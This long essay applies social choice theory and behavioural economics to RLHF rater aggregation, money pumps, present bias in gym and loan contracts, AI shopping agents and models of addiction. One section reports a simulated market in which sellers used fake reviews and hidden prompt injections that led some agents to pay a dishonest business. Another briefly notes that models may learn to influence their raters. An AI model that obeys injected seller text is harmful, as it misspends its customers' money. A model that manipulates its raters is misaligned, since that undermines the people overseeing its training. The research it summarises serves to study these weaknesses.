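Raters who judge an AI model's outputs are in a similar position to voters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the AI model to produce responses that score highly. If raters disagree, the scores have to combine their judgements somehow, whether or not anyone has thought about which voting rule to use.

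Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should use social choice theory to choose deliberately who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. In one of their examples, 23 people truthfully rank three options, and the winner depends only on which voting rule is applied to those rankings. C wins under the Borda count, A wins under instant-runoff voting, and B wins under ranked pairs, which settles the contests between pairs of options in order of their margins.

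Researchers have also worked out which rule standard RLHF resembles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that it is close to the Borda count. The usual reward model assumes that raters prefer response y to response z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score, and the probability rises from 0 to 1 as y's lead over z grows. If developers have unlimited comparisons and the model can give each response any score, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate against the alternatives equal its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they win. If every pair comes up equally often, this ranking matches their ranking by Borda points.

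Maya's trick therefore works in this idealised version of RLHF. Suppose three raters rank four responses as the friends ranked the films, apart from occasional slips. Maya can give A the highest score by lying about only two of the six pairs, claiming to prefer both C and D to B.

Many developers first replace the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Maya's lie then fails, because the other two raters outvote her on every pair that includes B. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to Copeland's rule once it has a fixed way to break ties, so other lies can succeed.

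The result can also change without anyone lying. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that the Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the three raters also see two near-copies of A, and each truthfully ranks them just below A. With six responses, first place is worth 5 points and last place 0, so A now beats B by 13 points to 12.

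### What one strategic rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who lie to influence how the finished model behaves. In their theory, a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, using the weights that the rater gives them. The training method estimates these weights from how consistently each rater prefers one response to another.

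Two recent methods for handling disagreement among raters are provably not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' average reward. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. A balanced response scores 1/2 on both features, while a curt one scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The balanced response has the higher total, 1 against 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, his reported reward for the balanced response is 0 and its total falls to 1/2. The method then chooses the curt response, and his true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

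The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible. The same lie can work there because it makes the balanced response appear to give the first rater nothing.

A single rater who lies can also do much more damage. In a simplified version of another of their examples, ten raters each get a reward of 0.9 from a good response and nothing from a bad one. An eleventh rater gets nothing from the good response and 0.01 from the bad one, which is full of rhymes. Nobody cares about rhymes, but she claims to love them and makes the bad response seem worth 10 to her, the most that anyone can report. The bad response wins with a reported total of 10 to 9, and the raters' true total reward falls from 9 to 0.01.

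Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad, but they prove this only for the worst case under Pessimistic Social Welfare. The example also depends on the other raters having mild preferences. If the good response were worth 5 to each of them, its total would be 50, and one rater's claim of 10 would make no difference.

### The cost of making raters honest

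Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof RLHF method with k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward.

The proof uses Gibbard's results on voting. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, so choosing it would give a total of 9.9. But a strategyproof method can only follow a single rater, choose between two responses fixed in advance, or pick one of these procedures by lottery. Following one rater gives a total of about 1. If there are many possible responses, two fixed in advance are unlikely to include the shared second choice. The method therefore achieves only about a tenth of the best total.

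To get around this limit, they propose using medians. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If a rater already gives rhymes more weight than the median rater, exaggerating further makes no difference.

Their guarantee depends on the model being able to adjust each feature independently. If it can, the best policy is to maximise every feature with a positive median weight and minimise every feature with a negative one. With an odd number of raters and precise estimates, this amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Raters can't gain by lying because each vote has only two options.

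Real responses often involve trade-offs that violate this assumption. For example, a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The theory also assumes that the developers know all the relevant features and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them.

Even under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates contain errors. If there are d features and each rater makes n comparisons, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so making four times as many comparisons per rater halves it. The comparisons also need to cover the full range of the model's possible behavior, because a rater who lies could push the model in any direction.

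With honest raters, the method falls short of the best possible average reward by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, and the second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Doubling the number of raters therefore reduces the first term but doubles the second, unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons.

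The first part shrinks because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows. In a real group, the two may differ however many raters there are. If 60% of raters mildly like jokes and 40% hate them, the median weight on jokes is positive, but the average may be negative.

Other researchers have proposed paying raters under schemes like the one the housemates used. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

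### Whether raters lie in practice

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can have a reason to lie, but they report no experiments and no data on human raters, so they don't show that raters do lie. They also assume that raters care how the finished model behaves, whereas someone paid by the task may care more about finishing quickly. The incentive to lie seems stronger for activists, companies whose products the model might recommend, or users who expect their feedback to shape later versions.

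Raters may have a reason to misreport even if they all want the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this problem for voters who all want the correct verdict. Suppose a jury can convict only if all twelve members agree. One juror has private doubts, but her vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. She may reason that eleven people are unlikely to be wrong, and vote against her own judgement. If others reason the same way, their votes reveal less about what each juror thinks. Raters could make a similar mistake if they try to guess what the others will choose.

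Even a strategyproof training method would accept a bribed rater's judgements, just as the median rule accepts the vote of the employee who fears losing the office. Elections use secrecy to reduce this risk, but secrecy is harder to combine with the median method, which has to keep each rater's answers together to estimate their weights. Developers could store the answers under a code instead of a name, but a rater who works at home can still photograph the screen for a buyer, so the process isn't receipt-free.

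Combining fewer judgements would also reduce the incentive to lie. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn what each user wants instead of serving an imaginary average user. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, each group could get its own style, so neither would need to outvote the other on style.

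However, Gârbacea would keep some safety limits the same for everyone, so people who disagreed about those limits could still gain by misreporting their preferences. She also acknowledges that personalised models could manipulate their users psychologically or trap them in filter bubbles. A related concern is that models trained on human ratings may learn to influence their raters.

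## Profiting from inconsistent preferences

The car buyer with circular preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by much more than a few dollars. He owns A. A dealer offers to charge him $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The buyer likes every swap, but he ends up with his old car and $3 less, and the dealer can start again.

Philosophers call this a money pump. They use it to defend transitivity by arguing that if someone would pay for a thing he could have kept for free, something must be wrong with the preferences that led him to do so. They don't claim that such dealers are common. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the buyer must know the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise the buyer may lose money only because the dealer knows more, which can happen to anyone.

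### Buyers who look ahead

A buyer who knows which offers are coming can escape the first scheme by working backwards from the last one. At the third offer, he would pay to swap car B for car A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and $3 less. He would rather have C and $1 less, so he would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then means getting C for $1, which he prefers to keeping A, so he makes that swap and stops.

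Gustafsson's answer is to have the dealer ask for the money first. The dealer offers to leave the buyer alone with A for $1. If the buyer refuses, the dealer will offer to swap A for B for free, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C for free. The buyer works backwards again. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the offer of B, he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So his choice now is between B and keeping A for $1, and he pays.

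The dealer threatens only to offer free swaps. The buyer could refuse them, but he pays because he knows he would accept them.

Other schemes also work against buyers who look ahead, such as one in which the dealer repeats any offer that the buyer rejects. But these schemes require the buyer to trust his future judgement even after he has made an irrational choice, and someone who has just chosen irrationally might reasonably expect to do so again. Gustafsson's scheme avoids this problem because the rational choice at the first step ends the scheme, so the buyer needs to trust himself only while he has made no mistakes. If his preferences would also stay the same after small changes in how much money he has, a longer version of the scheme can take more than $1,000,000 from him.

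One objection is that the buyer may care about more than cars and money. He might prefer B to "A for $1, when I could have had A for nothing", and so refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that if any such detail can make two outcomes different, we could excuse any series of choices, and no preferences would count as inconsistent. He would therefore treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

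Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because people with sensible preferences can also lose money to them. Suppose someone offers you a little money, then a little more, and so on without end, but if you never stop accepting, you must give it all back and pay a penalty. Accepting each offer seems reasonable, even though you lose money if you accept them all. Gustafsson again replies that you can look ahead. If you expected to accept every later offer, you would be better off refusing the first, so rationality can't require you to accept them all.

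### Buyers who stick to a plan

The buyer could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. He would keep both A and his dollar. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson considers several accounts of how it might work.

The buyer might stick to the plan even though he would prefer to take C when the dealer offers it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since the buyer's preferences are supposed to include everything he cares about. Making the plan might instead change his preferences, so that he no longer wants C. But if he has to give up his circular preferences to escape the dealer, that suggests they were irrational to begin with. Or the plan might make him unable to accept the offer. But people can usually break their plans, and a way to bind himself would be an extra option that the dealer's scheme doesn't include.

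A more promising idea is that the buyer cares about keeping to his plans, or about not being a money pump. Gustafsson objects that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone. Once the buyer has lost the chance to keep A for free, that chance is like money already spent, and it shouldn't affect what he does next.

These objections concern whether a resolute buyer is rational, and they don't show that he would lose money. Someone with circular preferences can avoid every money pump by never making the trade that would complete it, so transitive preferences are not the only protection. This policy may make him turn down swaps he would like, and how much he gives up depends on how often he meets such dealers.

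Neither protects against the other practices. Bob, who pays Alice $4,750 not to press her button, cares only about money and ranks every outcome consistently. A smoker may also consistently prefer a cigarette to the money it costs. Nobody can profit by leading him through a cycle of trades, but a tobacco company can still profit by selling him a packet every day.

### Preferences that reverse with time

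The customer who paid to swap apple vouchers lost money because his preferences reversed when day 50 arrived. His preferences on any one day need not have been circular.

Economists traditionally assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each year of delay. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind just because time has passed. If they prefer $100 now to $200 in three years, they also prefer $100 in six years to $200 in nine, because the gap is three years in both cases.

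Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, argue that most people would choose the $100 in the first case and the $200 in the second. They cite experiments in which people and animals discounted rewards hyperbolically, according to the formula

value = value without delay / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. With k at 0.5 per year, $200 in three years is worth $80 now, which is less than $100. But $200 in nine years is worth about $36, and $100 in six years only $25.

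Economists often use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If u₀ is a person's utility now and u₁, u₂ and so on are their utilities in later periods, they maximise

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The present has a weight of 1, and a period t steps away has a weight of βδᵗ. The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β applies equally to every future period, and a person whose β is below 1 has present bias.

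Suppose a loan contract lets the borrower repay $100 next month or $150 the month after. Her β is 0.5, her δ is 1, and we measure utility in dollars. When she signs, both payments are in the future, so they feel like $50 and $75, and she would rather pay the $100. When the first payment falls due, it feels like the full $100, while the $150 still feels like $75, so she puts off paying.

A naive borrower doesn't foresee this. She signs expecting to pay $100, whereas a sophisticated borrower with the same β knows she will pay $150. If the loan would pay for a repair worth $120 to each of them next month, only the naive borrower will take it. She expects to gain $20 but loses $30. The sophisticated borrower would accept the same loan if the lender removed the option to pay late.

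People can also be partly naive. Let β̂ be what a borrower believes her β will be next month. She expects to pay on time if β̂ × 150 is more than 100, so she makes the mistake if she thinks her β will be above 2/3. A lender who knows her true β can also exploit a much smaller error by raising the late payment to $199. If she thinks her β will be 0.51, she expects the late payment to feel like $101.49, so she plans to pay the $100. Her β is actually 0.5, so the late payment feels like $99.50 and she defers.

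Ainslie and Monterosso think people can resist temptation by bargaining with their future selves. They compare these selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by giving in but all do worse if everyone gives in. On this view, a person who sees today's choice as part of a series has a reason to hold out, which is something like the resolute buyer's policy. A naive person may rely too much on their ability to hold out.

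### Paying not to go to the gym

Gyms are a good place to look for naive customers, because exercise takes effort now and brings benefits later. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England between 1997 and 2001. They matched the clubs' billing records with daily attendance records.

At two of the clubs, members could pay a standard fee of $85 a month until they cancelled, pay ten times the monthly fee for a membership that expired after a year, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Many members' employers paid part of the fee, so DellaVigna and Malmendier limited the price comparison to people who paid at least $70 a month themselves.

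There were 866 such people on monthly contracts. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 with the pass. About 80% of them would have saved money by using passes for the same number of visits. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they paid.

Monthly members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract. They paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, but they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay for more than a year. Annual members lost close to nothing on average over their whole membership, partly because their contracts ended unless they renewed them.

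All this makes sense if members overestimated their future self-control. In a separate survey of 48 people at a shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month. At that rate, the monthly members would have paid about $8 a visit, and their contract would have been a good deal. The club members went 4.17 times a month. The survey respondents and the club members were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but researchers later found a similar gap at a gym where they could observe both the plans and the visits of new members. Those members planned to go three times a week, but by the end of the second month they were going about once a week.

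DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several other explanations:

- **The records missed some visits.** The clubs had good reason to keep accurate records, because they reported attendance to the employers who subsidised memberships. Staff swiped each member's card during the visit.
- **Members disliked the risk of a large bill.** The sums are too small for this to matter much.
- **Buying a pass was a nuisance.** It involved a short form, and filling it in would have had to feel like a cost of more than $70.
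- **Membership made people feel virtuous.** If so, they should have been keenest to keep the annual contract, which is the bigger commitment.
- **They forgot to cancel.** This could explain the delays, but people who know they are forgetful should avoid contracts that renew automatically. It also doesn't explain why they chose a flat fee in the first place.
- **Staff talked them into it.** One group of 1,566 members had a health insurer that told them they could pay $6 a visit. They chose the monthly contract anyway and paid $10.31 a visit. Sales pressure could still explain some of the other results, but not the forecasts at the mall.

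Members may instead have known their weaknesses. A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee to make herself go more often, since each visit is then free. That could explain the high price per visit, but she would also cancel soon after she stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member who rarely goes would delay cancelling by an average of 5 days if her β were 0.8, and by less than 15 days even if it were 0.5. The actual delay was over 60 days. A naive member, who always expects to cancel tomorrow, would take about that long with a β of 0.7.

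The records can't show whether members overestimated their self-control or something more general, such as how efficiently they would get through unpleasant tasks. The clubs profit either way and, like the apple trader, don't need to deceive anyone.

### Why competition may not help

Competition may not stop a gym or lender from taking advantage of naive customers. Economists modelled a competitive credit market and found that a rival lender would not necessarily win these customers over with a fairer contract.

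In the model, a borrower receives a loan and can repay it on two later dates. She mostly buys things for future use, such as a house or a car, so she isn't yet tempted by anything immediate when she signs. Lenders compete until they make no profit. For simplicity, the interest rate is zero, and she can't switch lenders after she signs.

Suppose each borrowed dollar brings one unit of benefit, and repaying x dollars on one date causes x²/200 units of hardship. Repaying $100 then causes 50 units, and repaying $200 causes 200, so it is better to spread the payments out. Two borrowers both have a β of 0.5, but only one of them knows it. Competition leads to these contracts:

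| | Sophisticated borrower | Naive borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $200 | $300 |
| Repayments she expects to make | $100, then $100 | $173, then nothing |
| Repayments she makes | $100, then $100 | $100, then $200 |
| Net benefit she expects | 100 | 150 |
| Net benefit she gets | 100 | 50 |

The naive borrower thinks she has found a bargain, since she can borrow $300 and repay only $173 if she pays it all on the first date. When that date comes, paying $173 would cause her 150 units of hardship. She could instead pay $100 now, which causes 50 units, and $200 later, which causes 200 but feels like 100. The two options feel equally bad, so the lender can make the second slightly more attractive to ensure she takes it.

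A fairer lender could offer her the sophisticated borrower's contract, but she would turn it down because it appears to be worth 100 and the other 150. The lender couldn't make money by explaining her mistake either, because she would then want the sophisticated borrower's contract, which earns no profit.

Competition does help her by getting her a larger loan. A monopolist would offer the same repayment options but lend her only $150, leaving her 100 units worse off than if she had never borrowed. Competing lenders give her the money a monopolist would keep, but the trap remains, and the larger loan is part of what attracts her to it.

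She would get the same contract and lose as much even if she were only slightly naive. If she believed her β was 0.51, she would expect the late repayments to feel like 152 units of hardship and would still plan to pay the $173. A tiny mistake about herself can therefore be very expensive, because lenders design the contract around it.

If lenders can't tell sophisticated borrowers from naive ones, they offer both the same contract. Sophisticated borrowers repay early on the cheap terms, while naive borrowers pay penalties that help fund those terms. Sophisticated borrowers may then have little reason to complain.

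Credit cards have some of the same features. Many charge no interest to customers who pay the whole bill within a month, but charge it on every purchase to customers who leave even $1 unpaid. One remedy is to ban large penalties for putting off small payments. In the model, this helps borrowers who are slightly naive, though those who are very naive may also need a cap on interest rates. In 2008 and 2009, American regulators and legislators restricted some penalties on mortgages and credit cards in similar ways.

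Lenders might also use large penalties to sort customers by how soon they can repay. But if borrowers didn't know how soon they could repay when they signed, we would expect lenders to charge more for early repayment and let people change the schedule cheaply, much as airlines sell expensive flexible tickets to business travellers. Real contracts tend to do the opposite. Defenders of payday loans, which are small loans at very high rates, argue that people accept the terms because they badly need the money. This may be true of many borrowers, and restricting credit would hurt them. Naive borrowers sign the same contract, so to tell the two groups apart we would need to know what they expected to repay.

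The model also measures the borrower's welfare by what she wanted when she signed. This standard is natural if present bias is a brief lapse, but someone who thinks her later preferences matter just as much could reject it. Even so, the naive borrower in the example has reason to regret her contract on the first repayment date, because she has to pay as much that day as the sophisticated borrower and twice as much afterwards.

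### AI agents as buyers

People are starting to let AI agents shop for them. These agents don't get tired or delay filling in forms, but they may have other weaknesses that sellers can profit from.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Language models acted for customers who wanted a particular meal or a building job, and other models acted for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, and pay for one of the offers it received. Its instructions were to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

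The agents were often useful. When the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than if they had picked the cheapest business with the right menu and not checked for things like parking.

The models' main weakness was taking the first offer. Every model chose the first proposal it received at least 60% of the time, and in some tests GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. The models rarely chose the third. If an agent takes offer A when A arrives first and offer B when B arrives first, no ranking of the two offers can explain its choices. These agents had instructions to look for the lowest price, whereas taking the first acceptable offer might make sense if waiting had drawbacks.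 Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell.

The agents also did worse when they had more options, which in theory never happens to a buyer with consistent preferences and time to spare. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.) Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers from them first, and accept one of those offers.

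The researchers also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in their descriptions that was written to look like an instruction to the AI. These tactics are closer to manipulation than to exploiting inconsistent preferences, since they give the agent false beliefs or bypass its judgement. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to several of them, and prompt injection often made these models send all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tactics.

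But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that always took the first offer in some tests. An agent that sees through a fake award can still overpay an honest seller who answers quickly, so developers have to test for the two weaknesses separately.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The experiments didn't include a money pump, because nobody tried to lead an agent through a series of swaps. The businesses also didn't learn from past sales. In a real market, sellers could find out which agents take the first offer and charge those agents more.

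## Economic models of addiction

Whether a tobacco company is exploiting a regular smoker depends on why he keeps buying. Economists have proposed four main explanations: he is following a sensible plan, he gives too much weight to the present, he finds resisting temptation painful, or he often smokes by mistake.

### Addiction as a plan

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences, look ahead, and make plans that they later carry out.

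In their model, a person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much he smokes, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock that represents his past smoking. The stock grows as he smokes and fades over time:

change in S per year = c − dS,

where d is the rate at which it fades. A larger stock makes him worse off, because it damages his health and may reduce his earnings. It also makes the next cigarette more appealing. A heavy smoker is therefore less content than a non-smoker but has more to gain from a cigarette.

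The smoker chooses the plan that gives him the most utility over his life, discounting the future at a constant rate σ. The "full price" of a cigarette is what he pays in the shop plus the money value of the harm it will do him later. He keeps smoking as long as the next cigarette is worth at least that much to him.

Becker and Murphy call a good addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. Past smoking makes a cigarette more appealing, but it also raises the full price, because each addition to the stock does more harm than the last. Near a steady level of smoking, the extra appeal wins if

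(σ + 2d)a > h.

Here *a* is how much each unit of stock adds to the appeal of another cigarette, and *h* is how quickly the harm from adding to the stock increases. Impatient people, with a high *σ*, are more prone to addiction because they care less about future harm. A high *d* has a similar effect because the harm fades sooner.

A smoker can meet this condition and still have a stable habit. If something makes him smoke more for a while, he gradually returns to his old level. The steady level is unstable only if

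(σ + 2d)a > h + d(σ + d)b,

where b is how quickly cigarettes lose their appeal as he increases his current smoking.

Suppose σ is 0.3, d is 0.5, a is 0.65, h is 0.425 and b is 1. The left side is 0.845 and the right side is 0.825, so the steady level is unstable. If that level is a stock of 10, the formulas imply that he should smoke at a rate of 0.6S − 1. With a stock of 10 he smokes 5 units a year, which replaces what fades. Above that stock his smoking keeps growing and he becomes a heavy smoker, while below it he gradually quits. For example, with a stock of 12 he smokes 6.2 and 6 fades, so his stock grows. With a stock of 8 he smokes 3.8 and 4 fades, so it shrinks.

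If the pull of past smoking weakens as the stock grows, there is also a stable level above the threshold, where his smoking stops growing. Most people then end up either abstaining or consuming a lot. Becker and Murphy say that cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern. Alcohol fits it less well, presumably because many people can drink without becoming addicted.

The threshold also explains how a temporary event can start a lasting addiction. If a stressful year raises the smoker's stock from 8 to 12, he will keep smoking after the stress ends. Becker and Murphy suggest that something like this happened to some of the American soldiers who used drugs in Vietnam, though most stopped after they came home. They also show that in very strong addictions, a tiny fall in the stock can change the best plan from heavy use to none, so rational addicts quit abruptly, even though it hurts.

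One objection is that real addicts are often miserable, and many say they want to stop. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because of a divorce or some other misfortune, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare a smoker who says he wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. They argue that each will do so when he finds a way that makes the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

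In this model, a seller doesn't harm an addict by selling to him on terms he understands. Even a free sample that takes him over the threshold leaves him better off by his own standards, because he knew where it would lead when he accepted it. The seller can harm him by hiding the damage, since the addict then misjudges the full price. As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the model implies that governments should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to other people.

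### Addiction with present bias

Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's stock of past use but give the smoker present bias, so he keeps putting off cutting down.

They cite several signs that real smokers are like this. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who had expected to quit were still smoking after five years, compared with 72% of the ones who had expected to continue.

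Some smokers also look for ways to make smoking less attractive. In one study, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. A rational addict might well buy something that made it easier to go without cigarettes, but he would not want a penalty that only made smoking worse.

Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, because a rational smoker might also keep trying in the hope that this time would be easier. The average American smoker tried to quit about every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that so many smokers would take so long to learn how hard quitting is.

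A seller can harm a smoker with present bias by selling him cigarettes that he had planned not to buy. The market may not protect him, even if he knows about his weakness and would pay for help. Gruber and Köszegi imagine a firm that sells an injection that makes smoking painful. Another firm could then profit by selling a drug that removes the pain.

A cigarette tax can help a present-biased smoker, because he does too little to avoid harming his future self. Gruber and Köszegi assume that smokers die 6.1 years early and that a year at the end of life is worth $99,110. On these assumptions, the harm to the smoker is $30.45 a pack, about a hundred times their estimate of the harm to others. They also assume a modest present bias (β = 0.9 from one month to the next), so the smoker ignores a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack.

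The best tax is lower than that. If H is the harm per pack and the smoker has no impatience beyond his present bias, it is

(1 − β)H × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)].

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each month, and λ is how much his smoking increases with each unit of stock. If d is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, the tax is $1.70. It is less than $3.05 because the formula applies to a sophisticated smoker, who already smokes less today so that his future self will smoke less.

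The tax that Gruber and Köszegi calculated ranged from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on the parameter values they tried. They rejected the lowest figure because it would require smokers to adjust to new taxes much more slowly than smokers actually did, and settled on a minimum of about a dollar. State and federal taxes averaged 65 cents a pack at the time. The tax should be higher for naive smokers, who restrain themselves less.

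This calculation gives the smoker's long-run preferences, which he would use to vote on a tax starting tomorrow, priority over his preferences when he lights a cigarette. Gruber and Köszegi argue that a small tax would benefit every one of his successive selves, since each loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less and gains when the others do the same. But the size of the best tax depends on which self's preferences count. An old smoker also has less to gain from a tax that restrains him later, because he has less life left.

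The model supports other restrictions too. Because smoking now leads to more smoking later, a government has a reason to be stricter with teenagers if it can't tax adults enough, and in restaurants if it can't regulate smoking at home.

### Paying to avoid temptation

A recovering alcoholic may cross the road to avoid a bar even if he is sure he wouldn't go in. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) explains this by modeling people as having preferences over menus, the sets of options they will later choose from. Present bias doesn't explain it, because it gives people a reason to avoid temptation only if they expect to give in.

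Every option has a value u, which is how good it would be if it were the only one available, and a value v, which is how tempting it is. When the time comes, the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The menu as a whole is worth

(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu).

This equals the u of his choice minus the cost of self-control, which is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of his choice.

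Suppose abstaining has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and drinking has a u of 2 and a v of 4. If he can only abstain, the menu is worth 5. If he can also drink, u and v add up to 5 for abstaining and 6 for drinking, so he drinks, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Someone who adds a drink to the menu makes him worse off by 3, although he accepts the drink willingly. In most of economics, an extra option can't harm a well-informed person with consistent preferences who is choosing alone.

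If the drink had a v of only 2, the totals would be 5 and 4, and he would abstain. The menu would still be worth only 3, because resisting would lower his utility by 2. He would therefore pay to avoid the bar even though he wouldn't drink there.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked in a laboratory for people who find it unpleasant to resist temptation. Participants did a tedious task, and the temptation was to stop and read a story. Beforehand, they said whether they wanted access to the story. Toussaert then followed the wishes of only some participants, chosen at random, so some people who had asked not to have the story faced the temptation anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants had preferences consistent with finding the temptation unpleasant to resist, and almost all of those who then faced it resisted. This is good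 evidence that resisting can be unpleasant, but reading a story in a laboratory is very different from using heroin.

In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2007) extend the model of temptation to addiction. They define consumption as compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen if he could have committed himself. A good is addictive if consuming it leads to more compulsive consumption of it. In the example, a period of drinking might raise the v of a drink from 2 to 4, so that someone who used to resist with effort now gives in.

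They conclude that taxes on drugs make addicts worse off, while prohibitive policies may make them better off. The drinker shows why, if a tax reduces the u of drinking but leaves it just as tempting:

| What he faces | What he does | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| He can only abstain | Abstains | 5 |
| He can abstain or drink | Drinks | 2 |
| A small tax reduces the u of drinking by 0.5 | Drinks | 1.5 |
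| A large tax reduces the u of drinking by 2 | Abstains | 1 |

The small tax takes his money without changing what he does, and refunding it would only return him to 2. The large tax stops him drinking, but he has to resist a temptation of 4 every time. Only removing the drink gets him back to 5.

Gruber and Köszegi reach the opposite conclusion about taxes, though their smoker also wants help with self-control. The models differ on what happens to someone who abstains because of the price. In Gruber and Köszegi's model he simply avoids some harm, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's he still suffers from wanting a drink. A tax could help him in Gul and Pesendorfer's model too if a high price also made drink less tempting. The example leaves out illegal sellers and people who enjoy a drink without any struggle, both of which count against prohibition.

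People who can't rely on the government may restrict their own future choices. In some versions of the 2007 model, the addict checks into a rehabilitation clinic, which works by removing the drug from his options, and goes back to the clinic after each relapse.

A seller can harm someone who struggles with temptation just by offering him something, but may earn more by tempting him less. Esteban, Miyagawa and Shum (2004), in *Nonlinear Pricing with Self-Control Preferences*, consider a shop with no competitors whose customers know how tempted they will feel inside. Those who expect a hard struggle stay away. If all customers are tempted by the more expensive, higher-quality version of a product, the shop earns most by stocking only one version and charging customers for not having to resist temptation. This protects only customers who can choose whether to go in, not someone who has to walk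 past a bar on his way home.

### Mistakes triggered by cues

In 2004 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that addicts often take drugs by mistake. In their model, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which he weighs his options sensibly. A cue, such as the smell of smoke or the sight of an old drinking companion, can put him in a "hot" state, in which he uses the drug whatever his preferences are. Past use makes the hot state more likely. They drew on research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that addictive drugs interfere with how the brain predicts pleasure.

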